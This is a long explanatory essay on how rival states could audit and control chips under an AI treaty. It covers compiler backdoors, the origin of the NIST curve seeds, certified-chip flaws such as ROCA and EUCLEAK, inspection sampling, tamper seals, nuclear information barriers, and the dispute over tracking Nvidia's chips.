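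Reviewers easily overlook rare cases, and testing can't cover them all. Formal verification avoids this problem by treating the circuit as a set of logical equations. A program then either proves that a stated property holds for every possible input or finds a case where it fails. For a root of trust, one property might be that the chip never runs firmware that has failed its signature check. If the designers publish the properties, B can repeat the proofs with its own software instead of taking A's word for them.

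The proof covers only the properties that engineers thought to write down. They might prove that the chip runs only approved firmware but forget to check whether its debugging port can reveal the key. The usual equations also treat every wire as 0 or 1. They leave out power use, and a voltage glitch can make the real circuit behave differently from what they predict, as happened with the RP2350. Separate methods can check masking, but they assume a limited attacker, for example one who can observe only a certain number of wires at a time. For closed memory or analogue blocks, engineers must use a model and assume that the real block matches it.

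lowRISC combines formal methods with simulation to check OpenTitan's defences before manufacture, and reports high confidence that they will work first time. Measurements on real chips have still been worth making. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes laboratory tests that led to several hardening measures, which will benefit future versions. The German institute worked with the design teams, and Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* adds that Google will soon use the chip in its data centres.

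### Back doors that aren't in the source

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that a program can contain a back door even when its source code is clean. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, he described two alterations to a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The first made the compiler add a back door to the Unix login program, which would then accept a password Thompson knew. The second made the compiler add both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source. Anyone who read that source, or the source of the login program, would find nothing wrong, but every new compiler would keep inserting the back door.

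David A. Wheeler proposed a way to detect this in 2005 and developed it in his doctoral thesis of 2009. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from a different origin:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The resulting program should do what the source describes, although its instructions will differ from those of the suspect compiler.
2. Use this new program to compile the same source again.
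3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler. If the suspect is honest, the two files should be identical, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's alterations, the files will differ, unless the second compiler has matching ones. The second compiler can have other flaws as long as it is free of that particular attack.

A chip design tool could carry out Thompson's attack by adding a circuit while it turns the chip's source code into a layout. Wheeler's method is hard to apply here because it needs the tool's own source code, which vendors of the leading commercial tools keep secret. B could check open-source tools such as Yosys and OpenROAD, but makers of advanced chips rely on the commercial ones. B also can't rely on comparing layouts from two design tools, because even untampered tools will arrange the cells differently. If the layouts did match, B would have verified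 only a file and would still have to compare it with the silicon.

It is more practical to check whether two versions of a circuit do the same thing. Chip designers already use programs called equivalence checkers to prove that a netlist has the same logic as its source. B could run several of them, including one written by its own engineers, so that an attacker would have to corrupt them all. But designers often add test circuits after the source is finished and run the comparison with test mode switched off, so the checkers could miss a change that acted only in test mode. They would also miss the small analogue Trojan that Yang and colleagues added after this stage, when the layout was finished.

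### Should physical defences stay secret?

Cryptographers have generally favoured openness since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained everything except the key. A key is easier to replace than a whole system. Makers of security chips still tend to hide their chips' physical defences, because an attacker who doesn't know where the sensors are has to use up time and chips finding them.

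They also have a commercial reason. Large customers want certified chips, and Huang says that under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, an open design may get a lower score. As he understands it, evaluators count a flaw as less serious if it is harder to find, and hiding the source makes flaws harder to find. Silicon also can't be patched, so a published flaw may help attackers for as long as people use the chip.

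Secrecy makes the first attack more expensive, but it protects later chips much less. Suppose that working out a hidden sensor layout costs A $10 million. That adds $1,000 per chip if A attacks 10,000 chips, and $10 per chip if it attacks a million. A state could afford either. If one of A's companies designed the chip, A already knows the layout, so the secrecy hinders only B.

Some physical defences follow Kerckhoffs's principle. IBM's mesh has a different pattern of tracks in each device, and the covers that Immler and colleagues built derive their keys from random variation. The makers can publish how these defences work because an attacker still wouldn't know the details of each device. For a treaty, this seems much better than a fixed layout that has to stay secret.

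### Three decades of doubt about a few numbers

Even a published specification can include numbers that outsiders can't explain. In 2000, NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations that many digital signature systems use. Each curve came with a seed, an arbitrary-looking number. Anyone could check that hashing the seed gave one of the curve's coefficients, but the NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining them.

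This left room for suspicion that the NSA had tried seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), which examines how much effort such sabotage takes, describes how a central authority could choose a curve to suit itself and supply whatever supporting data the public would accept. Most specialists thought a back door in the NIST curves implausible. But Dual_EC_DRBG also had unexplained constants, and in that case the evidence of a back door is strong.

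According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story about the ECDSA curve seeds was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023, and the colleague who wrote the code didn't remember the details. In October 2026, an internal version of Anthropic's AI model Claude found in under half an hour that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which somebody had started with the time on the computer's clock.

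In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds. For the widely used curve P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The program generated 160-bit candidates in turn and rejected those that gave unsuitable curves, and the 1,842nd candidate became the seed.

A coincidence is practically impossible. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. With 8,000 candidates for each second, there are about 5 × 10¹¹ seeds of this kind, out of about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible 160-bit numbers. The chance that an unrelated seed would be one of these candidates is roughly 1 in 3 × 10³⁶.

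The discovery also limits how freely the NSA could have chosen the seed. Researchers had described a hypothetical attack that needed 70 bits of freedom in that choice, or about 10²¹ options. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had barely 30 bits, or about a billion options, which he considers too few to hide a back door. The program accepts roughly twice as many seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the others weren't used. For P-256, it accepted the 876th candidate before reaching the published one. Valsorda's allowance of 16 candidates more than covers these unused seeds.

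Researchers could settle the question only because the NSA had used such a simple method to produce the seeds. If it had taken them from a good source of physical randomness and kept no record, nobody could have shown that the seeds were free of manipulation, even though they would have been.

The designers of a treaty chip can avoid the problem by agreeing on a procedure before they generate any constants. For example, A and B could each choose a random number in secret and publish its hash. Once both hashes were public, they would reveal the numbers and combine them, so neither side could steer the result. Taking digits from a famous number such as π isn't enough by itself, because someone can try different numbers and formulas until one gives the result they want. The designers could also record their other choices, including tool versions, settings and the reasons for each exception,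 while the people who made them could still explain them.

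## How could rival parties audit the same chips?

Most buyers of security chips can't examine them, so they rely on a laboratory's certificate. The two main certification schemes are Common Criteria, which about 30 countries recognise, and FIPS 140-3.

In both schemes, the manufacturer chooses and pays an accredited private laboratory. Under Common Criteria, the manufacturer also writes the "security target", which lists what the chip protects and against which threats. The laboratory reads the design documents, tests the chip and, at the higher levels, tries hard to break it. A government body, such as Germany's BSI, supervises the work and issues the certificate. Under FIPS 140-3, NIST and its Canadian counterpart do this. The public can read a summary, but the design and the laboratory's detailed findings stay confidential.

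Ross Anderson has long complained that manufacturers shop around for the laboratory that will give them the least trouble. B would have stronger objections, because a company that A might control would pick the examiner and define the test, and B could not read the results. China and Russia also don't belong to the Common Criteria arrangement, so they would rely on certificates that other governments supervise.

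### Two flaws that certified chips carried for years

Even an honest laboratory with full access can miss a serious flaw. RSA, a widely used method for encryption and signatures, relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can split that number into its primes has the private key. Finding large primes takes a small chip a long time, so the chipmaker Infineon used a shortcut in its software library. Every prime had the form

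p = kM + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where M is a fixed product of small primes, and k and a are random. This left far fewer possible primes than the length of the key suggested. In a 512-bit key, for example, each 256-bit prime contained only about 99 bits of randomness.

In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed how to work out a private key made by Infineon's chips from its public key, without touching the chip. Using rented computers, the attack, known as ROCA, would cost less than $100 for a 1024-bit key and about $40,000 at most for a 2048-bit key. Infineon's library was secret, so the researchers found a pattern in the keys by studying large numbers of them.

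The chips had carried the flaw since at least 2012 and were certified under both Common Criteria and the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards contained them, and Estonia had to suspend the cards' digital certificates. Infineon issued updates and pointed out that BSI had certified the library without anyone finding a mathematical weakness.

*EUCLEAK*, a 2024 paper by Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab, described another flaw in Infineon's library. To make an elliptic-curve signature, a chip picks a fresh secret number and computes its inverse. On Infineon's chips, the time taken to compute the inverse depended on the number. Roche recorded the radio emissions of a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to accounts, and used them to work out the secret number and then the private key. An attacker would need a few minutes with the opened device and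 about €11,000 of equipment. The YubiKey's maker, Yubico, had already switched to its own library in newer models, but owners can't update the older ones.

By Roche's count, the flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. If each evaluation had an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance of all 80 missing it would be about 1 in 4,600. So the evaluations were probably not independent. The laboratories may have used similar methods, or trusted a library that others had already approved.

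### An audit that both sides carry out

Rivals could remove some of these weaknesses by doing the audit themselves. Researchers have proposed most of the parts, which would fit together like this:

1. A and B agree on a design. Their experts read the source, repeat the proofs and settle on one layout file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors may have to test the design many times during development.
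2. Inspectors from both sides watch the foundry make the chips. They compare the masks with the layout file and account for every wafer, including rejects.
3. When the chips are finished, each side picks some at random.
4. Each side takes its chips to its own laboratory and destroys them to compare them with the layout file.
5. A and B seal the remaining chips together and record the identity of each chip and seal.
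6. After A has installed the chips, inspectors return without warning. They check the seals and take a few more chips away to destroy.

Watching the foundry may be the hardest step to negotiate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates chip factory inspections, using cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year. But in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect intense resistance at the most advanced factories, because inspectors could learn the trade secrets that keep firms like TSMC and Nvidia ahead. This objection is convincing for AI chips but matters less for a small guarantee processor made with older technology.

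Inspectors could stay at the gate instead. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Its inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile factories but could not enter the trucks or the sites, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*. Similar checks at a foundry would help B count the chips but would not show what was inside them.

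B should choose chips at random only after A can no longer alter any of them. If A knew in advance which chips B would take, it could leave those alone and alter the others. To keep either side from steering the choice, A and B could exchange hashes of secret numbers, then reveal and combine the numbers, as they might do for a design's constants. The chips that B takes can't go back into use, because A wouldn't know what B had done to them.

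In the laboratory, inspectors have to examine the firmware as well as the circuits. Baker and colleagues note that malicious firmware might hide itself when a chip measures its own firmware, so inspectors may need to read the memory holding the first program the chip runs directly from the silicon. The two sides would also need a procedure for disputes, because if B said it had found a Trojan, A could accuse B of inventing it. They might then examine more chips together in a third country's laboratory.

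Inspectors could visit less often after the hardware is first checked. Harack and colleagues expect them to do most of their work during that first check, then return when A replaces equipment, when B demands a visit, or at random. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) also propose telling owners at short notice to send back particular chips. They rate such requests as highly effective, though nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

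A 2026 criminal case shows why inspectors should do more than read serial numbers. American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas of the missing servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works, examine labels for tampering, and compare people's credentials with names submitted in advance.

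Visits of this kind are possible today, but a full hardware audit is not. Ansari cites a four-level framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues for auditing AI companies. The highest level includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests of hardware samples, and Brundage and colleagues consider it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### How many chips do inspectors have to destroy?

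Suppose that A has altered a fraction f of the chips, and that an inspection catches an altered chip with probability d. One inspection of a randomly chosen chip then succeeds with probability fd and fails with probability 1 − fd. All n inspections fail with probability (1 − fd)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one altered chip is about

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

If A has altered 1% of the chips and inspection always detects an altered chip, B has a 95% chance of finding at least one by inspecting 300 chips. If inspection detects only half of the altered chips examined, the chance drops to 78%. As a rule of thumb, B needs about 3/(fd) inspections for a 95% chance, where f is the fraction of chips altered and d is the probability that inspecting an altered chip reveals the alteration.

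The rule slightly overstates the number of inspections needed when B takes a large share of the chips, because it doesn't account for B never picking the same chip twice. If A has altered 10 of 100,000 chips, the rule gives 30,000 inspections, but the exact answer is about 26,000. This table gives the exact figures, rounded, for a 95% chance of detection among 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each.

| Altered chips | Inspections if d = 1 | Inspections if d = 0.5 | Value of chips destroyed if d = 1 |
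|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 59 | $0.9 million |
| 1,000 | 300 | 600 | $9 million |
| 100 | 2,950 | 5,900 | $89 million |
| 10 | 26,000 | 52,000 | $780 million |
| 1 | 95,000 | impossible | $2.9 billion |

These numbers are acceptable for a treaty that limits large training runs, because A would have to alter thousands of chips to gain much. B may not need a 95% chance of detection. By Cankaya's rule, a loss ten times the expected gain deters A if the chance of detection is above 10%. If A has altered 1% of the chips, 11 perfect inspections would give B more than a 10% chance of detecting an altered chip.

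Sampling is nearly useless when one altered chip can do the damage. Harack and colleagues give the example of a modified device in a group of linked AI chips, where it could access large amounts of unencrypted data. If B bought 100,000 chips from a company in A and ran its most secret models on them, it would have to destructively inspect nearly all of them to be 95% sure of finding a single altered chip. A hidden switch that shuts chips down is easier to find, since A would need to put it in many chips to do serious harm.

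The sample also has to be small enough to photograph in a reasonable time. At the speed of the 28 nm test described earlier, one microscope would need about 15 months to photograph the cells of 300 small guarantee processors. For 300 chips as large and finely made as Nvidia's H100, it would need 4,200 years, based on the earlier estimate of 14 years per chip. Taking the sample before assembly would also save money, because B would destroy only the small processors and not the AI chips.

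Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the work by stripping each copy of a chip down to a different layer and photographing all the layers at once. A few copies are enough if A changed the masks, because every chip made with them has the same alteration. But the method works badly if A altered only some chips. If a chip has 100 layers, the alteration shows in only one, and inspectors examine one layer per chip, d falls to 0.01. B would then need about 30,000 inspections to find an alteration present in 1% of the chips. B can't avoid the problem by proving that the other chips match the ones it examined, since Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two advanced chips are identical.

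A more serious weakness of the formula is that it treats every inspection as an independent chance to catch A. If A swaps two cells that look the same under the microscope, d is zero and the size of the sample makes no difference. If B thinks there is a 20% chance that A has found such an alteration, B's overall chance of detection can't exceed 80%, however many chips it destroys. The 80 evaluations that missed Infineon's flaw may have shared a similar blind spot. B would do better to examine some chips with a different method than to enlarge the sample.

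Later inspections add to the sample if altered chips stay in use. If 1% of the chips are altered, destroying 50 a year gives B about a 40% chance of detecting the alteration in the first year and 95% after six years. That could be too late if A needs the chips for only one training run.

### Instruments that two enemies can accept

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the early 1990s. Inspectors can confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would reveal secrets about the design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurements but shows only a result such as "pass" or "fail". Under the UK government's definition, both parties must approve the equipment as meeting an agreed specification, being unable to acquire sensitive information and performing only agreed tasks. An inspector might still distrust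 such a device. Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes the physicist Alexander Glaser as saying that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

In 2007 Britain and Norway began joint research on how to verify the dismantling of warheads, the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes exercises involving two fictional countries, nuclear-armed Torland and non-nuclear Luvania. Norway played Torland in 2008 and 2009. In 2010 Britain and Norway swapped roles, and Norwegian inspectors visited a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment.

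The hosts in 2010 had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. They did not provide plans of the building or explain how the warhead containers were made. Without these, the inspectors could not judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work on the containers, or identify routes someone might use to remove nuclear material. They also could not rule out that the hosts might fool the detector. Fire and explosives rules cut their time inside and made it harder to talk to each other. The inspectors left without fully understanding the facility, although both governments wanted the exercise to succeed.

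Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that parties should agree on detailed procedures long before a visit, because a cautious host will restrict an improvised one. Data centre inspections need the same preparation, because A could obstruct one without breaking any rule if the agreement doesn't specify which racks B may open and what A must reveal about them.

Norway and the United Kingdom also built an information barrier together that checked whether the ratio of two types of plutonium was above an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio. They wrote its software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in low-level code, to find out which version was easier to check. They tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again in 2014. It worked in the laboratory, but they called it a research tool that would be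 challenging to use in a real inspection.

No country has yet built a barrier that both sides would accept. Kütt and Glaser wrote in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) that they knew of none that satisfied both the host and the inspector, despite almost thirty years of research. One reason, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), is that the host may examine the device alone to make sure it won't leak information, which gives the host an excellent opportunity to tamper with it.

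Kütt and Glaser tried to make the device easier to trust by building it around the 6502, a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have mapped its complete circuit. The chip's age also helps, because nobody who made it could have known that it would one day measure warheads. Their prototype, an Apple IIe computer with two added circuit boards, could detect subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes.

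Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built a barrier without digital chips. It uses about 500 simple components, such as resistors and single transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or take apart one at a time. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal that might contain secrets. The device distinguished highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a real weapon part, from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. Someone could still tamper with the detector, the cables or the power supply, and the researchers have not worked out how the parties would certify the components.

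### How quickly can someone defeat a seal?

Once the parties have inspected something, they need seals to protect it until the next visit. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years testing seals used on cargo, medicines and nuclear material. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) added 198 seals to an earlier survey, and the team's total later reached 244. About 19% of these played a role in nuclear safeguards.

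Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that a team defeated all the seals it examined. The attacks took between three seconds and two hours, and averaged four minutes. More expensive seals took little longer to defeat, with each extra dollar adding less than a second. Johnston (2006) wrote in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* that every seal can be defeated, and that makers and users typically overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat.

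Most of the attacks involved opening the seal, closing it again and repairing the damage. A random pattern that nobody can copy would not stop this by itself, because the attacker puts the original seal back on. The covers that Immler and colleagues built should do better, because a hole in the cover stops the device from rebuilding its key, but so far only the designers' own tests support that. In *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues recommend having people try to defeat security measures to find their weaknesses. A and B could each have their own specialists try to defeat a proposed seal before adopting it. Harack and colleagues also propose large public prizes for finding flaws in verification equipment.

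An imperfect seal can still be very useful because inspectors can check it on every chip without destroying any. Suppose that A breaks and repairs the seals on 10 of 100,000 chips, and that an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing each repair, again independently of the others. Checking all the seals would have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of exposing A, whereas destroying 300 chips to inspect them would have only about a 3% chance. If A has practised until its repairs fool every inspector, checking more seals won't help.

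### Where chips differ from warheads

Chips are easier to audit than warheads in some ways. A host can let inspectors cut open a random sample of a few hundred chips, which it wouldn't allow with its warheads. Inspectors can also compare the chips with a layout file. For warheads, Kowitt and colleagues describe comparing each object with a "golden copy", a warhead that the parties already accept as real, for example because inspectors picked it at random from deployed weapons.

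Other differences favour a cheater. Inspectors can measure the physical properties of enriched uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project (2025)* points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes forbidden computations from permitted ones. They would depend on records that the chips produce, so if the audit of the chips were faulty, the rest of the inspection would be unreliable too.

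Using very simple electronics also has limited value here. The Apple IIe has to handle about 2,000 radiation counts a second. A device that monitors an AI server's traffic has to handle roughly 100 gigabytes a second, according to Baker and colleagues, so it needs a modern chip, which inspectors can't check one transistor at a time. A warhead instrument also works for only a few minutes while both sides watch, but a guarantee processor has to work for years in A's building, and there may be millions of them.

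*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)* reports Baker's more hopeful 2023 argument that states could reduce the difficulties of verifying AI agreements to a level they had managed with nuclear weapons, if they focused on chips and developed the methods and institutions in advance. The sampling arithmetic supports him for agreements about large training runs. But nuclear inspectors have yet to agree on a single trusted instrument for warheads, so the nuclear precedent is weaker for the guarantee processor itself.

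Unlike a box of resistors, chips can also change after an inspection. A firmware update could alter what A's guarantee processors count even after B has confirmed every transistor in them. A and B would therefore need a rule like FlexHEG's, under which no update takes effect unless several states have signed it.

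## Would a country accept chips that another government can control?

If several states have to sign every update, A can't secretly change what B's chips do, but it can refuse to sign an update that B needs. Most ways of controlling a chip from outside similarly solve one problem and create another. Suppose a company in A sells 100,000 AI chips to B. A's government wants each chip to report its location so that it can tell whether B is passing chips to a country under sanctions. B's government sees a foreign power keeping a list of its data centres. If the chips also need A's permission to run, A can cut off smuggled ones, but B has to worry that A will cut off all of them in a dispute.

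### What each mechanism lets its controller do

| Mechanism | What A gains | What B may fear |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | the chip's rough position | a map of B's computing capacity |
| Usage report | the amount or type of work done | exposure of secret projects |
| Region lock | chips that stop outside an approved area | a shutdown if A turns off the servers that confirm the location |
| Expiring licence | chips that stop unless A renews | pressure through late or refused renewals |
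| Remote off-switch | chips that stop on command | a shutdown without warning |
| Control of updates | the ability to add any of the above later | all of the above, and sabotage such as subtle errors |

One type of location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its attestation key and returns. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds or less means that the chip is within 80 km (50 miles). But a smuggler who had copied the key could leave a small computer near the server to answer in the chip's place. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

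An expiring licence is harder for B to evade than an off-switch. B can block a shutdown command by disconnecting its data centre, but a chip with an expiring licence stops unless a new licence arrives. An expiring licence also takes effect more slowly. If B's 100,000 chips have 90-day licences with evenly spread renewal dates and A refuses to renew them, about 1,100 chips would stop each day. Half would still be running after 45 days, which would give B time to negotiate or retaliate.

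### The Clipper chip

The United States tried to build government access into hardware in 1993, when it proposed the Clipper chip for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. To identify the right key, they would need a block of data that the chip sent with each call. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless this block passed a 16-bit check.

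In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories tested a prototype and showed that a user could send a fake block instead. A random fake had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and Blaze's equipment needed about 42 minutes on average to find one that did. The user kept the strong encryption, but investigators could no longer decrypt the calls. The NSA, which had designed the cipher, replied that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would probably choose a simpler method. Users who didn't cheat had to trust the government with their keys. Companies and civil liberties groups opposed the chip, and the government had abandoned it by 1996.

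### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

On 15 May 2025, eight members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the bill would require AI chip makers to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month.

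China reacted to American proposals for chip tracking before Congress had passed any of them. In July 2025 the American government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker AI chip designed for China to comply with export controls. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Vietnam Star reported that Chinese officials also warned the company against adding tracking features. The regulator published no evidence of a back door. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so security may not have been its only motive.

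Nvidia replied in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in. Four months later it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets data centre operators monitor and locate their chips. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*, reported that the company again denied having a kill switch.

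In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Act, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he said this in an interview MIT Technology Review published on 12 November. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

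On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence. It gave no start date. Fleet Intelligence is software that lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. It already covered more than 100,000 chips, but TechPowerUp notes that it had been largely optional until then. By 9 December, the Chip Security Act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

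### Smuggling against foreign trust

In support of the Act, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026), he told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

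The smuggled chips could matter, even though Nvidia had argued in October that they were "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. If all 140,000 were in one data centre and each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about two days.

The Fund also argues that location checks need little new technology, because Nvidia's chips can already sign attestation reports. A software update could add the checks, and prototypes already run on the H100. Companies would hold the location data and alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Data centres with no outside connection could use on-site audits instead. The Fund expects the United States could then sell more chips to friendly countries, because it would no longer have to restrict whole regions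 to stop smuggling.

Critics fear that the Act will create new weaknesses and drive customers away. Shao (2026), a law student at New York University, argued that the Act's enforcement mechanisms might not achieve their security aims and could harm the American chip industry. The security risk depends a good deal on the mechanism. Software that answers location requests can have flaws like any other program, but a flaw in an off-switch could let an attacker shut down every chip that has the switch.

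The Fund responds to comparisons with Clipper by saying that a location check reads no private data, needs no new hardware and would not be secret. These differences are real, but if Nvidia can add location checks with a software update, it can also change them with one. The Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, yet the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring them. A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in a later law.

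Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Foster intends to propose a stronger law next year, under which advanced AI chips would need an operating licence before they could connect. A foreign government that accepts location checks today has to consider that the same chips might later need an American licence.

The US government can impose all this without other governments' agreement, as with the licences that CNAS proposed, though Aarne and Petrie note that transparency would still help trade. Customers who dislike the terms can look for another supplier, but few sell the most advanced chips. Rival states negotiating a treaty, however, can refuse to sign. They might accept control if several states had to approve updates, nobody could disable the chips remotely, and the designs were public.

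### Updates that several governments sign

In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme for jointly signed FlexHEG updates, a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, each hold a signing key. The factory puts the matching public keys into every guarantee processor. Every approver must sign each update, and a chip locks down if its current update expires.

A could therefore shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign anything. If it had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, it could disable its rivals' chips and keep working. To guard against this, Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend the current update when they can't all agree on a new one.

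The difficulty is how many signatures an extension should need. Let n be the number of approvers and e the number who must sign an extension. A group of n − e + 1 states can block it by refusing. But a group of e states could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for their own chips. For five approvers, the choices look like this:

| Signatures needed for an extension | States needed to shut down all the chips | States needed to keep old rules secretly |
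|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The last two numbers always add up to n + 1, so protecting the chips better against blackmail makes secret extensions easier. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips attest to which update they are running. That would expose a secret extension unless A claimed that the affected chips had been lost. They also suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers its signatures and does not sign conflicting updates, but they leave the details to further research.

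The scheme would probably suit states that hold keys much better than states that don't. Aarne and Petrie propose that smaller states share one key as a bloc. Malaysia and Singapore, where many of the cloud companies affected by the new American rules operate, might then get only a small say in how their own chips work. Because approval must be unanimous, the state most willing to take risks can also hold up any new safety rule. B would still have to verify that the factory installed the right keys and that no hidden function bypasses the signatures.

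### Chips that nobody can disable

The second condition rules out Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, because an update that expires after three months is in effect an expiring licence. States that want no remote disabling at all would need an agreement based only on verification, in which the chips would report what they had done but never block any use. An owner could always decline to report, and the other states could respond by imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement.

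A verification agreement can't physically restrain a state that openly breaks it, but Aarne and Petrie think it would probably be more stable than an agreement that the chips enforce. If state A breaks a verification agreement, state B can respond immediately with its own unrestricted chips. If the chips enforce the agreement and A finds a flaw that frees its own, B's chips remain restricted while A builds a lead.

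They illustrate this with a simple model of two rivals. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning an AI race is worth W. Losing the race, or a catastrophe that harms both sides, is worth 0. If c is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first to leave wins if there is no catastrophe, leaving pays when

W(1 − c)p > 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest W = 1.5 and c = 0.1, so A would gain from leaving only if its chance of winning were above 74%. If A values victory at twice the value of the agreement (W = 2), the threshold falls to 56%. The model also treats defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic and that correcting it could make leaving more attractive.

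They also describe a compromise in which each chip needs a licence from any one of several major states, so it would stop only if all of them refused. This would protect B from a shutdown by A alone, but one sympathetic government could keep smuggled chips running. Another option is to let a chip without a current licence keep doing small computations and running models that the states had already approved. B's hospitals could then keep using their AI systems during a dispute. Aarne and Petrie consider this option very difficult to build into early versions.

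An update could add an off-switch to a chip that was built without one. B would therefore need to be able to refuse updates, but refusing them might leave known security flaws unfixed.

### Published designs

If the chip's design and firmware were public, B could check whether they contained a shutdown command and what information a location check sent. B would still need the audits described earlier to confirm that its chips matched the published version. Publication also doesn't limit what the holders of the signing keys can do later, so this condition supports the other two but can't replace them.

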